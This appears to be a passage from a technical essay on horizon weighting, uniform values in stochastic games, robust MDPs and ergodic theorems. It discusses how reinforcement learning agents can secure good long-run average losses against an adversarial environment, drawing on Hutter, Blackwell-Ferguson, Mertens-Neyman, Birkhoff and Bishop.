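Hutter's preferred choice gives turn k, counting from 1, the weight 1/(k(k+1)). This equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the weights from turn k onwards add up to 1/k, and half of that falls on the next k turns. At turn 100, half the remaining weight falls on the next 100 turns, and at turn 10,000 it falls on the next 10,000, so no one has to choose a time scale in advance. Hutter compares this to people, who at the age of k years rarely plan for more than about the next k years.

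These weights also have a long tail. According to a table in Leike (2016), *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, covering 99 percent of the remaining weight takes a number of turns about 99 times the agent's age. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, it takes 459 turns at any age.

The weight of a turn depends on its number, not on how far away it is, so the agent doesn't change how it compares two future turns. Other ways of planning can be inconsistent. Suppose every turn has loss 1, except that the agent may once reduce the current turn's loss, to 1/k on turn k. An agent that always plans two turns ahead, counting both equally, prefers to wait one more turn, because 1/(k+1) is less than 1/k. It faces the same choice on the next turn, so it never uses the reduction. With Hutter's weights, the agent waits on turn 1 and uses the reduction on turn 2.

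### When past and future averages agree

Hutter compared the running average up to now with the *future average*, which is the weighted average loss from turn k onwards, rescaled so that the remaining weights add up to 1. Hutter's theorems give conditions under which each average settles over time. They measure the horizon by the remaining weight divided by the current turn's weight, which gives 1/(1−γ) for ordinary discounting and k+1 for the weights 1/(k(k+1)). The weights must never increase from one turn to the next and must have a finite sum.

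- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age and the running average has a limit, the future average has the same limit.
- If the horizon grows at most in proportion to age and the future average has a limit, the running average has the same limit.
- If both limits exist, they are equal, however the horizon grows.

This is because a running average settles only if each run becomes short compared with the history before it. A horizon at least proportional to age then covers many runs, so the future average settles too. Conversely, the future average settles only if runs become short compared with the horizon. If the horizon is at most proportional to age, the runs are also short compared with the history, so the running average settles.

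Hutter worked through several of the cases below. "Geometric" means ordinary discounting, "quadratic" means weights of 1/(k(k+1)), and "harmonic" means weights close to 1/(k ln² k), which make the horizon grow faster than age.

| | Horizon at turn k | Growing runs | Doubling runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | | settles at 1/2 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Future average, geometric | 1/(1−γ) | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 0 and 1 |
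| Future average, quadratic | k+1 | settles at 1/2 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Future average, harmonic | about k ln k | settles at 1/2 | settles at 1/2 |

Under geometric weights, when an agent is at the start of a long run, almost all the remaining weight falls within that run. Under quadratic weights, the nth bad run in the world of growing runs and the good run after it each have a weight of about 1/(2n³), so they balance. In the world of doubling runs, under the same weights, each bad run takes up half of the weight that remains when it starts, however late it comes, so the future average keeps swinging. Under harmonic weights, the future average does settle for the doubling runs, but slowly. After about a million turns, the current run still carries about 5 percent of the remaining weight.

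Hutter also proved that neither condition can be weaker. For any weights whose horizon doesn't grow at least in proportion to age, some sequence has a running average that settles but a future average that doesn't. For example, with γ = 0.99, bad runs of 69 turns could start at turns 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on. They are so rare that the running average goes to 0, but the future average is at least 0.5 at the start of each run.

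When the horizon grows faster than age, the opposite can happen. Hutter's example has rare bad runs that each last from some turn k to turn 2k, with longer and longer gaps between them. The future average goes to 0, but at the end of every bad run at least half of all turns so far have been bad. An agent with harmonic weights would come to regard these runs as negligible, even though each lasts as long as the agent had lived before the run began. This is an argument for the quadratic weights, under which the future average converges exactly when the past average does.

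These theorems don't turn a tail condition into a useful law, because they describe one sequence at a time and give no deadline for the improvement. A law would still need a bound like cn + K to limit how long Murphy can delay it.

### Learning with a growing horizon

Later work uses growing horizons to make learning possible in environments more general than MDPs. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current plausibility, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one horizon, and then draws again. They proved that the agent's expected future loss approaches the lowest possible if the true environment is among its countably many hypotheses.

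Leike and colleagues also bound the agent's total regret, by assuming that the world is *recoverable*. This means that, when t is large, an agent that behaves as badly as possible up to turn t and then switches to the best policy does almost as well from then on as one that followed the best policy all along. A growing horizon makes this much easier to satisfy. Suppose a mistake leads to 50 bad turns. With γ = 0.99, those turns make up 39 percent of the remaining weight at any age. They suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows like √t. After a million turns, the same 50 turns make up about 2.5 percent.

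They show that if the horizon grows without limit, every communicating world with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent can't observe the state directly, but this fails when γ is fixed.

The horizon must not grow too fast either. Leike and colleagues prove that regret per turn goes to 0 if the world is recoverable and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its current horizon on exploration, which is also a fixed share of its life so far. Matolcsi's stove, which takes half a lifespan to test, causes the same kind of loss. Hutter's quadratic weights are therefore just outside the range the theorem covers, although they are the natural choice for making the two averages agree.

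The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and it assumes that one hypothesis describes the world completely, an assumption infra-Bayesianism was meant to avoid. Leike and colleagues also warn that approaching the best possible future loss does not protect an agent from traps. Once the agent has fallen into one, all its actions are equally bad, so they all count as optimal.

Dong and colleagues got an explicit rate by letting the horizon grow even more slowly. Their agent estimates the discounted value of each action in each situation it can distinguish, and corrects the estimate after every turn. At turns 20, 40, 80 and so on, it sets its horizon to the fifth root of the turn number and resets its counts. If the agent's summary of the past leaves out nothing it needs, its total regret over T turns, compared with any policy with averaging time τ, grows roughly like T^(4/5). The time it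 takes to catch up with such a policy grows like τ^5. The agent doesn't need to be given τ or the length of its life, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states in the world.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated service station where fast service costs more but slow service drives future customers away. Two simpler agents never switched from slow service. An agent with a smoothly growing horizon learned that its choices affected later arrivals, and its average reward rose. The improvement took far longer with the theorem's schedule, because that schedule gives a horizon of only about 15 turns after a million turns. They concede that this may be much too slow in practice. They conjecture that in some worlds any agent needs a time of order τ³ to plan well over a horizon of τ turns.

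## Can one policy do well at every long horizon?

The bounds so far limit what the world may do to the agent. The agent must also choose a policy, and the best one can depend on a horizon it doesn't know. Hutter shows that the limit of the best policies, as the horizon grows, can be a bad policy. In the earlier example, the agent can reduce the current turn's loss from 1 to 1/k on turn k, but only once. If it lives for exactly m turns, it does best to wait until the last one. With discount factor γ, it does best to wait about 1/√(1−γ) turns, which is 100 for γ = 0.9999. The best waiting time grows without bound as the horizon does, so an immortal agent that follows the limit policy waits forever and never uses the reduction.

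One turn makes no difference to a long-run average, but a small change to the example makes the mistake raise the average loss. Suppose that acting on turn k reduces the loss to 1/k on that turn and every later one. Over m turns, the total loss is (k−1) + (m−k+1)/k, which is lowest when k is about √m. The best average loss is about 2/√m, which goes to 0 as m grows. The limit policy still waits forever, so its loss is 1 on every turn.

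The agent can avoid this by settling for slightly less than the best. If it acts on turn 100, its average loss is below 0.02 at every horizon of 10,000 turns or more. Waiting until turn 1,000 brings the average loss below 0.002 at every horizon of a million turns or more. No policy has a long-run average loss of exactly 0, but for any tolerance above 0, some policy keeps its average loss within that tolerance at all sufficiently long horizons.

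### The uniform value

Game theorists have defined this idea for **stochastic games**, in which two players' choices together determine each turn's loss and the probabilities of the next state. One player is the agent, who wants a low loss, and the other is an opponent who wants a high one. For a known number of turns n or a known γ, the game has a *value*. The agent can keep its expected average loss from rising above this number, and the opponent can keep it from falling below.

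*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) defines what the players can achieve without knowing the horizon. The agent can uniformly guarantee v if, for every ε > 0, it has a single policy and a number n₀ such that its expected average loss over the first n turns is at most v + ε for every n ≥ n₀, whatever the opponent does. The opponent can uniformly guarantee v if it can keep the loss at or above v − ε in the same sense. If both can, v is the **uniform value** of the game. The same policies also work for every γ close enough to 1.

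The number n₀ must cover everything the opponent might do, and a tail condition offers no such number.

Without an opponent, a single policy can be exactly optimal for every γ above some threshold. Such a policy is called **Blackwell optimal**. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has one that uses no memory or randomness. For example, suppose one policy has a loss of 0.5 on every turn, while another has a loss of 1 on each of the first ten turns and 0.4 on every turn after that. Their discounted averages are 0.5 and 1 − 0.6γ^10, so the second policy is better for every γ above about 0.982.

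The proof generalizes this example. If a policy depends only on the current state, its discounted average is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies of this kind, their ranking stops changing once γ passes the last value at which two of these ratios cross.

In one of Renault's examples, the best policy for γ near 1 alternates between two states forever, but an agent that knows it has a fixed number of turns does better by leaving the cycle three or four turns before the end. No policy is therefore exactly optimal at all long horizons, although alternating forever gets closer to optimal as the horizon grows.

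### The Big Match

An opponent makes the problem much harder, as a game that Gillette introduced in 1957 shows. On each turn of the **Big Match**, the opponent makes the turn good or bad while the agent, without seeing this choice, decides whether to wait or stop. (Renault states the game in rewards, which are converted to losses here.)

| | Opponent makes the turn bad | Opponent makes the turn good |
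|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | loss 1, game continues | loss 0, game continues |
| Agent stops | loss 0 forever | loss 1 forever |

The opponent can guarantee an average loss of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin on every turn. If the agent knows γ, it can also guarantee 1/2 by stopping on each turn with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ), which is about 1 percent when γ = 0.99. But if the agent uses that 1 percent policy when γ is really 0.9999, and the opponent makes every turn good, the agent will almost certainly stop early, and its expected discounted loss is 0.99. As γ goes to 1, the probability of stopping goes to 0, so the limit policy waits forever, and the opponent can then make every turn bad.

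Letting the stopping probability depend on the turn number doesn't help. If the probabilities add up to infinity, the agent is certain to stop eventually, and an opponent that makes every turn good causes a long-run loss of 1. If the sum is finite, there is some turn N after which the agent is unlikely to stop. The opponent makes every turn good up to N and bad afterwards. An agent that stopped before N has a loss of 1 forever, and one that is still waiting will probably keep waiting through the bad turns.

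In 1968, Blackwell and Ferguson found a policy that works. The agent keeps a score s, the number of good turns so far minus the number of bad ones, and stops with probability 1/(s+M+1)², where M is a whole number chosen in advance. With M = 10, it stops on the first turn with probability 1/121. If good turns are ahead by five, the probability falls to 1/256, and if bad turns are ahead by five, it rises to 1/36. If bad turns are ahead by ten, the agent stops for certain.

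If the opponent makes every turn good, the agent has a 1/11 probability of ever stopping, because it becomes less likely to stop as its score grows. If the opponent makes every turn bad, the agent stops by the eleventh turn and has no further losses. While the agent is waiting, bad turns can't outnumber good ones by more than M, so its total loss after n turns is at most n/2 + M/2. This bound has the form cn + K, and here the agent enforces it by its own choices. Whatever strategy the opponent uses, the policy's long-run expected loss is at most 1/2 + 1/(2(M+1)), or about 0.545 for M = 10 and 0.505 for M = 100. The uniform value of the Big Match is therefore 1/2.

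### All finite games

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value if both players see the state and each other's past actions. Their policy also keeps a score of how well the agent has done compared with the value of the game. On each turn, the agent plays the optimal discounted policy for some γ, which is closer to 1 when the score is higher. In the Big Match, this means the agent stops less readily when its score is high.

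The proof requires the discounted value's rises and falls to add up to a finite total as γ goes to 1. Bewley and Kohlberg had shown that near γ = 1 the value is a power series in some root of 1−γ. Such a series meets this requirement, so a player who keeps adjusting γ doesn't lose much through the changes in value.

The newest result, in Neyman's *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), extends this to all ways of weighting time in which the weights add up to 1 and never increase from one turn to the next. These include the average over n turns, the discounted average and the weights 1/(k(k+1)), whose horizon grows as the game goes on. In any finite game, for any tolerance, a single policy is nearly optimal for all weightings that are close enough to one another, and its expected loss varies little among them. Finitely many groups of nearby weightings cover them all, so a finite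 set of policies is enough. Neyman's motivation is climate policy, where governments have to act despite disagreeing about the discount rate.

A policy of this kind may have to take past losses into account even when they no longer affect the state of the world, which conflicts with the usual advice to ignore sunk costs. Neyman explains that if events so far have favoured some weightings, the agent may have to adjust its later play to protect its results under the others. A single decision-maker in a finite MDP doesn't need to remember past losses in this way.

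Without the condition that weights never increase, no single policy in the Big Match is nearly optimal for every slowly changing weighting, as *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) shows. Such a weighting can ignore the first million turns and count only the second million. If the agent uses the score policy with M = 10, the opponent can make the first million turns good and the second million bad. If the agent stopped during the good turns, it has a loss of 1 forever. Otherwise, its high score almost certainly keeps it waiting through nearly all of the bad turns. Its expected average loss over the second million turns is therefore close to 1. The policy protects the average counted from the first turn, so the opponent can use early good turns to offset later bad ones, just as Murphy can under a cn + K law.

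### When the value never settles

For a single history of losses between 0 and 1, the running average has a limit exactly when the discounted average from the first turn has one as γ goes to 1, and the two limits are equal. Mathematicians call a theorem *Tauberian* if it infers the limit of the running average from the limit of the discounted average. Whether the best achievable averages are related in this way is less obvious when an agent can choose a different policy for each horizon.

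Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin proved in 1992 that, for a single decision-maker with any number of states, the value over n turns converges as n grows, at a pace that doesn't depend on the starting state, if and only if the discounted value does so as γ goes to 1. The two limits are then equal. Renault includes a generalization to two-player games. In finite games where the players see the state, both values always converge.

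Outside that class, they may not. *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (Vigeral, 2013) keeps the number of states finite but lets each player choose any number from an interval as an action. Two of the game's four states are temporary, one with loss 0 and one with loss 1, and the other two are permanent versions of these. In the temporary state with loss 0, the opponent wants to leave. If it chooses too high a number, it risks making that state permanent, and if it chooses one too low, it may stay there for most of the game. The best choice depends on the horizon and moves towards 0 as the horizon grows.

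Vigeral designed transition probabilities that are continuous but whose ratios oscillate infinitely often as the actions approach 0. In one version, the discounted value never settles as the horizon grows. It swings between about 0.47 and 0.53, moving from one extreme to the other each time the horizon grows about 23-fold. A more extreme version can be built in which the agent can guarantee a loss of 0 if the game lasts a million turns, but the opponent can guarantee a loss of 1 if it lasts ten million.

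According to *Communicating Zero-Sum Product Stochastic Games* (2017), all known counterexamples of this kind use transition probabilities or action sets that finitely many polynomial inequalities can't describe. That makes them unlikely to arise in models built for practical use.

Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, found a counterexample with seven states and two actions, in which the players always know whether the current loss is 0 or 1 but can't fully observe the state. While the loss is 1, only the agent's choices matter. It can wait or try to switch the loss to 0, but trying may make the loss of 1 permanent. To reduce that risk to 1/2^n, the agent has to wait for n favourable signals in a row, which takes about 2^n turns on average. The opponent has the same problem in reverse while the loss is 0, except that it can only reduce its risk to even powers of 1/2 (1/4, 1/16,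 1/64 and so on).

For a player who accepts a risk r, the combined loss from risk and delay is about r + 2(1−γ)/r, which is lowest at r = √(2(1−γ)). If the horizon is 131,072 turns, the ideal risk is 1/256. Both players can choose it, and the value is close to 1/2. If the horizon is four times as long, the ideal risk is 1/512, which only the agent can choose. The opponent must choose a risk that is off by a factor of 2, which raises its loss from 2 to 2.5 times the ideal risk. The agent's share of the two players' total loss is then 2/4.5, so the value is close to 4/9. The value keeps moving between these two levels as the horizon grows. The game disproved two conjectures of Mertens, one of which was that the value of every such finite game converges.

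### Planning against Murphy

The standard model closest to an agent that faces Murphy is the robust MDP, in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) worked out what an agent can achieve in a robust MDP over unlimited time. They assume that the agent sees the state, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the permitted sets include their boundaries. What the agent can achieve depends on whether the opponent can choose the probabilities separately for each action.

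If it can, as Murphy can under an infra-Bayesian law, some policy that depends only on the current state and never randomizes has the lowest worst-case long-run average loss. The same policy is optimal whether one uses the upper or the lower limit of the average, and whether or not the opponent can remember the past. For every ε, the policy is also within ε of the best worst-case loss for all γ close enough to 1. So such an agent can use one simple policy at every long horizon if it knows the law and sees the state.

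If the opponent must commit to one choice for all actions in a state, the Big Match can arise again. Against an opponent whose probabilities never change, the agent can keep its worst-case loss to 1/2 by tossing a coin on the first turn to decide whether to stop at once or wait forever, but any policy that ignores the turn number has a worst-case loss of 1. In other games of this type, no policy is optimal, although some come arbitrarily close.

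The opponent can have the same problem as Hutter's immortal agent. In one of their examples, the agent has no choices and starts in a state with loss 0. On each turn, the opponent makes it leave with probability α. When it leaves, it moves permanently to a state with loss 1 with probability 1−α, or to one with loss 0 otherwise. The smaller α is, the higher the long-run average loss, but at α = 0 the agent never leaves and loses nothing. The opponent does the most harm with α = 0.091 when γ = 0.99, and with α = 0.0099 when γ = 0.9999. As γ goes to 1, the expected loss from the opponent's best choices approaches 1, while the choices themselves approach α = 0, which causes no loss.

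Exact Blackwell optimality can fail even when the opponent chooses separately for each action. Grand-Clément and colleagues constructed two actions whose permitted sets have boundaries that cross infinitely often. As γ goes to 1, the worst case moves along these boundaries and the better action keeps changing, though the difference between the two actions shrinks to zero. They also proved that this can't happen for sets definable with polynomials and exponentials, which include almost all the sets used in practice.

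One way to find such a policy would be to solve a single discounted problem with a high enough discount factor γ. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) gives an upper bound on the threshold above which every optimal discounted policy is Blackwell optimal. For robust MDPs, Grand-Clément and colleagues found this bound too close to 1 to be useful even in very simple cases. They instead propose algorithms that gradually raise γ or the number of turns. In tests with 20 states, on problems such as replacing machines and managing a forest, the error shrank roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but they could not prove any rate of convergence.

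An infra-Bayesian agent may not see the state, and then the theorem for robust MDPs doesn't apply. Ziliotto also has a counterexample in which one player sees the state and the other learns nothing about it, which is closer to the position of an agent facing Murphy. The best worst-case loss V(Λ) might therefore not converge as γ goes to 1. Learnability doesn't require it to converge, because regret compares the agent with the best policy for the same γ. But if it doesn't, the only level of loss that a sufficiently patient agent can count on is the highest level that V(Λ) keeps returning to.

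## When do long-run averages settle?

An opponent can keep a running average swinging forever, but chance alone usually doesn't. If the probabilities that govern the world stay the same over time, the running average settles with probability 1. But this may take arbitrarily long, so an agent that knows only that the average will settle doesn't know how long to wait.

### Stationary worlds

A random process is **stationary** if every pattern of events is as likely to begin on one turn as on any other. For an event B, such as "three bad turns in a row", let T⁻¹B be the same event one turn later. The process is stationary if P(B) = P(T⁻¹B) for every B. A world with a fair coin toss every turn is stationary. So is the earlier robot that performs perfectly forever or terribly forever depending on a single coin toss, because its chance of a bad turn is one half on every turn.

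Birkhoff's ergodic theorem implies that in a stationary world with losses between 0 and 1, the running average has a limit with probability 1. The lecture notes *Ergodicity* point out that this limit can differ between histories. The robot's average, for example, approaches 0 in some histories and 1 in the others.

An event is *invariant* if dropping the first turn of a history never changes whether the event occurs. "The running average approaches 1" is an example. A process is **ergodic** if every invariant event has probability 0 or 1. The robot isn't ergodic, since its average approaches 1 with probability one half. In a world that is both stationary and ergodic, almost every history has the same limit, which is the expected loss on a single turn:

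(ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ + ... + ℓₙ₋₁)/n → E[ℓ₀] as n grows, where ℓₜ is the loss at turn t.

*The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem*, a later chapter of the same notes, proves Birkhoff's theorem by cutting each history into blocks. Let U be the upper limit of the running average. An average started at any later turn has the same upper limit, so it eventually comes within ε of U. We end a block there and start the next one, so each block has an average of at least U − ε. Some blocks may be very long, but because the process is stationary, the chance that a block needs more than N turns is the same whichever turn it starts at, and it becomes negligible for large N. The expected average over a long stretch is therefore at least E[U], up to an arbitrarily small error. It also equals E[ℓ₀], so E[ℓ₀] ≥ E[U]. The same argument shows that E[ℓ₀] is at most the expected lower limit. Since the lower limit never exceeds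 the upper one, the two are equal with probability 1.

An agent that plans for the worst could rely on stationarity. Under stationarity, the expected loss is the same on every turn, so the expected discounted average equals it for every γ. If a law required the rest of the world to be stationary with an expected loss of at most c, Murphy could not cause an expected loss above c, and the law would not need to specify a window or γ.

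But this law would be false in the world of growing runs. Late in that world, almost every turn has more than 1,000 turns left in its run. If the world were stationary, the same would have to be true of the first turn. The same argument applies to a million turns or any other number, so the first run could never end. Like any ceiling on expected loss, the law also allows the robot's coin toss at c = 0.5.

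### What an agent has to assume

Many worlds have a long-run average without being stationary. If good and bad turns strictly alternate, starting with a good one, the chance of a bad turn is 0 on even turns and 1 on odd turns, but the running average still settles at 1/2. A process is **asymptotically mean stationary** (AMS) if the average probability of every event settles, which means that for every event B the limit

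P̄(B) = lim (1/n) × [P(B) + P(T⁻¹B) + ... + P(T⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾B)]

exists. P̄ is itself stationary, and its name is the *stationary mean*. For the alternating world, it describes a world that alternates in the same way but starts with a good or a bad turn with equal probability. According to *Characterization of Information Channels for Asymptotic Mean Stationarity and Stochastic Stability* (2012), every process whose probabilities repeat in a cycle, as they do with the seasons, is AMS.

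Gray and Kieffer's *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures* (1980) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for the ergodic theorem to hold. Schönhuth's *The ergodic decomposition of asymptotically mean stationary random sources* credits Gray, Kieffer and Dowker with showing that the running averages of all bounded measurements settle exactly when the process is asymptotically mean stationary (AMS). A *bounded measurement* is any rule that assigns each turn a number within fixed limits, based on what happens from that turn on.

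If the share of turns on which B happens settles in almost every history, then its expected value settles too, and that expected value is the average probability in the definition of AMS. Conversely, if P is AMS, then every invariant event has the same probability under P and P̄. One such event is that the running average settles. By Birkhoff's theorem, this event has probability 1 under P̄, so it has probability 1 under P.

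An agent that cares about only one loss can assume less than AMS. In the world of growing runs, the average loss settles at 1/2 even though the world isn't AMS. Each run is one turn longer than the last, so we can work out any turn's number from the events after it. We can therefore define a measurement that is 1 on turn 1, turns 4 to 7, turns 16 to 31 and so on, and 0 on the rest. Its running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

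The long-run average is undefined without some such assumption, but the assumption doesn't protect an agent against Murphy. It has the same weakness as a tail condition, because a world that begins with any number of bad turns and then becomes stationary is still AMS.

### One history and the average of all histories

Even when the long-run average settles in every history, the average over all possible histories can be misleading. A standard example is a bet that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 if a fair coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows 5 percent a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent a round.

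| Rounds | Average over all histories | Median history | Share of histories ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10²¹ | about 10⁻²³ | about 0.01% |

A few enormous fortunes produce the high average. Wealth isn't stationary, but the change in its logarithm is, because each round adds 0.405 or −0.511 with equal probability. By Birkhoff's theorem, the average change settles at −0.053 in almost every history, which corresponds to a factor of 0.949 per round.

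If the player can choose what share of her wealth to stake, her expected wealth grows fastest when she stakes everything. But in a typical history, her wealth grows fastest when she stakes a quarter, at about 0.6 percent a round, and shrinks if she stakes more than half.

The disagreement is less serious when losses are between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss on each turn is 1 if the player has less than she started with, and 0 otherwise. If she always stakes everything, her average loss goes to 1 in almost every history, and so does the expected average. No single history can dominate the expectation, because no loss exceeds 1. With bounded losses, the long-run average in one history can differ from the average over all histories only if different histories have different limits, as they do for the robot with the coin.

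Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot with this problem. It earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10, but each trip carries a 1 percent chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The direct route yields about 89 points per trip on average, against 80 for the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it, and earns about 8,900 points in total. On the safe route it would pass that total after 112 trips and keep earning.

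Standard algorithms don't solve the betting problem. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to stake less than everything but still lost money over time. Algorithms that maximize average reward don't help either, because they use an expectation over histories, which is highest when the agent stakes everything.

Baumann and colleagues show that in a finite world, the two averages agree in the long run if, under the agent's fixed policy, the world ends up in a single group of states that keep recurring and doesn't move through them in a strict cycle. The averages can differ if rewards depend on earlier rewards, as in the bet, if the agent can fall into a trap, or if it may start in either of two disconnected parts of the world. Other agents that are still learning can also make the world non-stationary from the agent's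 point of view.

They review three remedies, each of which led to better results in the betting game:

- The agent learns a transformation of its total reward and trains on changes in the transformed total. For the bet, the logarithm is such a transformation. This method needs a record of how the total developed over a whole run.
- The agent adds the long-run growth rate to its objective, estimating it from the geometric mean of its results over the last N steps.
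- The agent faces the same choice many times within one training episode, so that it experiences how results compound.

The last two again require someone to choose a length, either N or the episode length. Researchers have tried all three only on fairly simple problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. There is still no good measure of how far a given task is from being ergodic.

### The dispute over economics

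The betting example comes from the physicist Ole Peters, who draws much wider conclusions from it. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Murray Gell-Mann propose that people should maximize the growth of their wealth over time, and claim that this resolves the fundamental problem of decision theory. Peters has also accused mainstream economics of assuming ergodicity without checking it. He mainly criticizes expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a value to each outcome and picks the option with the highest expected value.

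Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory ranks probability distributions and assumes nothing about averages over time, so it can be applied to a choice made only once. They also give an example in which growth is a bad guide. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10, except that with a probability of 1 in 10,000 it multiplies it by 10^(−200,000). A has the higher average growth rate, at −3 powers of ten per round against about −19 for B. But A leaves her with less than a cent, while B leaves her with $10 million with a probability above 99.9 percent.

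This is a fair objection to using the growth rate for every decision. The disaster in B happens about once in 10,000 rounds, and the person plays only three, so the growth rate describes a period far longer than the one she cares about. Any other average over unlimited time carries the same risk.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard investment problem. A risky asset has an expected return μ and variance σ², and a safe asset returns r. Maximizing growth means putting a share (μ−r)/σ² of one's wealth in the risky asset. Expected utility theory, with the most common type of utility function, gives a share of (μ−r)/(Rσ²), where R measures risk aversion. The two shares are equal when R = 1, which means valuing wealth by its logarithm. With μ = 7 percent, r = 3 percent and σ = 20 percent, a growth maximizer puts everything in the risky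 asset and a person with R = 2 puts in half.

Toda calls Peters's approach pseudoscience on the grounds that it makes too few testable predictions. For example, it gives no rule for how much to spend and how much to save over a lifetime. The label seems too strong, since Toda accepts that the investment rule is testable. Both sides accept the arithmetic of the bet but disagree about whether a person ought to maximize growth, which the ergodic theorem can't settle.

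### No deadline for settling

Birkhoff's theorem gives no speed of convergence, and Krengel (1978), in *On the speed of convergence in the ergodic theorem*, showed that no speed can be guaranteed for a large class of ergodic systems. These systems move the points of the interval from 0 to 1 around without changing the total length of any set. For any such system and any sequence of positive numbers that goes to 0, however slowly, one can divide the interval into good and bad points so that the gap between the running average and its limit exceeds any fixed multiple of that sequence infinitely often. One such sequence is 1/ln(ln n), which is still about 0.18 after 10^100 turns.

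Convergence can be slow even when the division into good and bad points isn't specially chosen. *Large deviations for generic stationary processes* (Lesigne and Volný, 2000) proves that convergence is arbitrarily slow for a "generic" measurement, meaning that measurements whose averages converge at any given speed are, in a precise sense, exceptions. Podvigin's *On possible estimates of the rate of pointwise convergence* shows that, for a fixed division, some system makes the averages converge as slowly as one likes.

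A simpler family of worlds shows why knowing that the world is ergodic isn't enough to choose a window. World n repeats n bad turns followed by n good turns forever, and the agent enters at a random point in this cycle. *Upcrossing inequalities for stationary sequences and applications* (Hochman, 2009) uses such processes in an example. Each world is stationary and ergodic, with a long-run average loss of 1/2, but with probability 1/6 the first 2n/3 turns are all bad. A window of 2n turns gives exactly the long-run average in world n, but for any window chosen in advance, some world in the family can begin with a longer bad stretch.

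An agent with a complete description of its world can compute how long the averages take to settle (in the mean-square sense) if the world is ergodic and its dynamics and losses are computable. Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner proved this in *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007). Without ergodicity, computing this time may be impossible even if the whole description is computable. So an agent that knows only that its world is ergodic can't compute the time because it lacks information about which ergodic world it lives in.

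### Few swings, however long they take

Although nothing limits how long the average takes to settle, there is a limit on how often it can swing on the way. An **upcrossing** of the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 happens when the running average goes from below 0.4 to above 0.6, and a downcrossing is the reverse. In 1966, Errett Bishop proved that in a stationary world the expected number of upcrossings of a gap from a to b, over all time, is at most

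E[max(ℓ₀ − a, 0)]/(b − a).

If every loss is 0 or 1 and half of all turns are bad, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.5 for the gap from 0.4 to 0.6. It depends on the world only through the losses on a single turn. In the family of worlds above, a larger n makes each swing longer without adding any swings.

*Bishop's (up)crossing inequality and lower semicomputable random reals revisited* (Andreev and Shen, 2025) gives a short proof that shows where stationarity comes in. We graph the total loss over any history of N turns, where each loss is 0 or 1. For a running average that starts at some turn, we draw a wedge from that turn's point on the graph, with sides of slopes 0.4 and 0.6. Each time the average swings across the gap, the graph crosses from one side of the wedge to the other. A player who starts at the same point and moves right, always keeping her slope between 0.4 and 0.6, stays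 inside the wedge, so she must hit the graph at least once per swing.

The proof works through the graph from right to left, counting the hits the player can't avoid from each starting height. These counts form layers stacked above the heights. Each turn's piece of the graph blocks a range of heights at most 0.6 wide, so it adds at most 0.6 to the layers' total width. Each step to the left also gives the player another turn to steer away from hits, which narrows every layer by at least 0.2. Over N turns, the layers can't lose more width than they gained, so the average number of unavoidable hits is at most 0.6/0.2 = 3.

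So in every history, random or not, the number of swings in either direction is at most 3 on average over all starting turns. This holds even in the world of doubling runs, where the running average counted from turn 1 swings across the gap forever. Most turns in a long history come late, and a running average started at one of them makes few swings before the history ends. In a stationary world, the expected number of swings is the same from every starting turn, so it is at most 3 from the first turn too.

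Later results show that a large number of swings is even less likely than Bishop's bound suggests. Avigad and colleagues report that Ivanov proved that, for losses that are never negative, the probability that the average falls from above b to below a at least k times is at most (a/b)^k. Kalikow and Weiss independently found a similar result, which, according to *Fluctuation bounds for ergodic averages of amenable groups* (2019), also covered averages over boxes in a grid of any dimension. Hochman extended exponential bounds to other quantities, such as how far one can compress a sample of the process.

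These bounds rule out endless doubling runs in any stationary world, and they give an agent a test it can apply after finitely many turns. In a stationary world, the probability of ten downcrossings of the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 is at most (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 percent. The doubling runs produce ten in about a million turns, so by then the agent has good evidence that its world isn't stationary. The growing runs don't fail this test, because their running average soon stays inside the gap.

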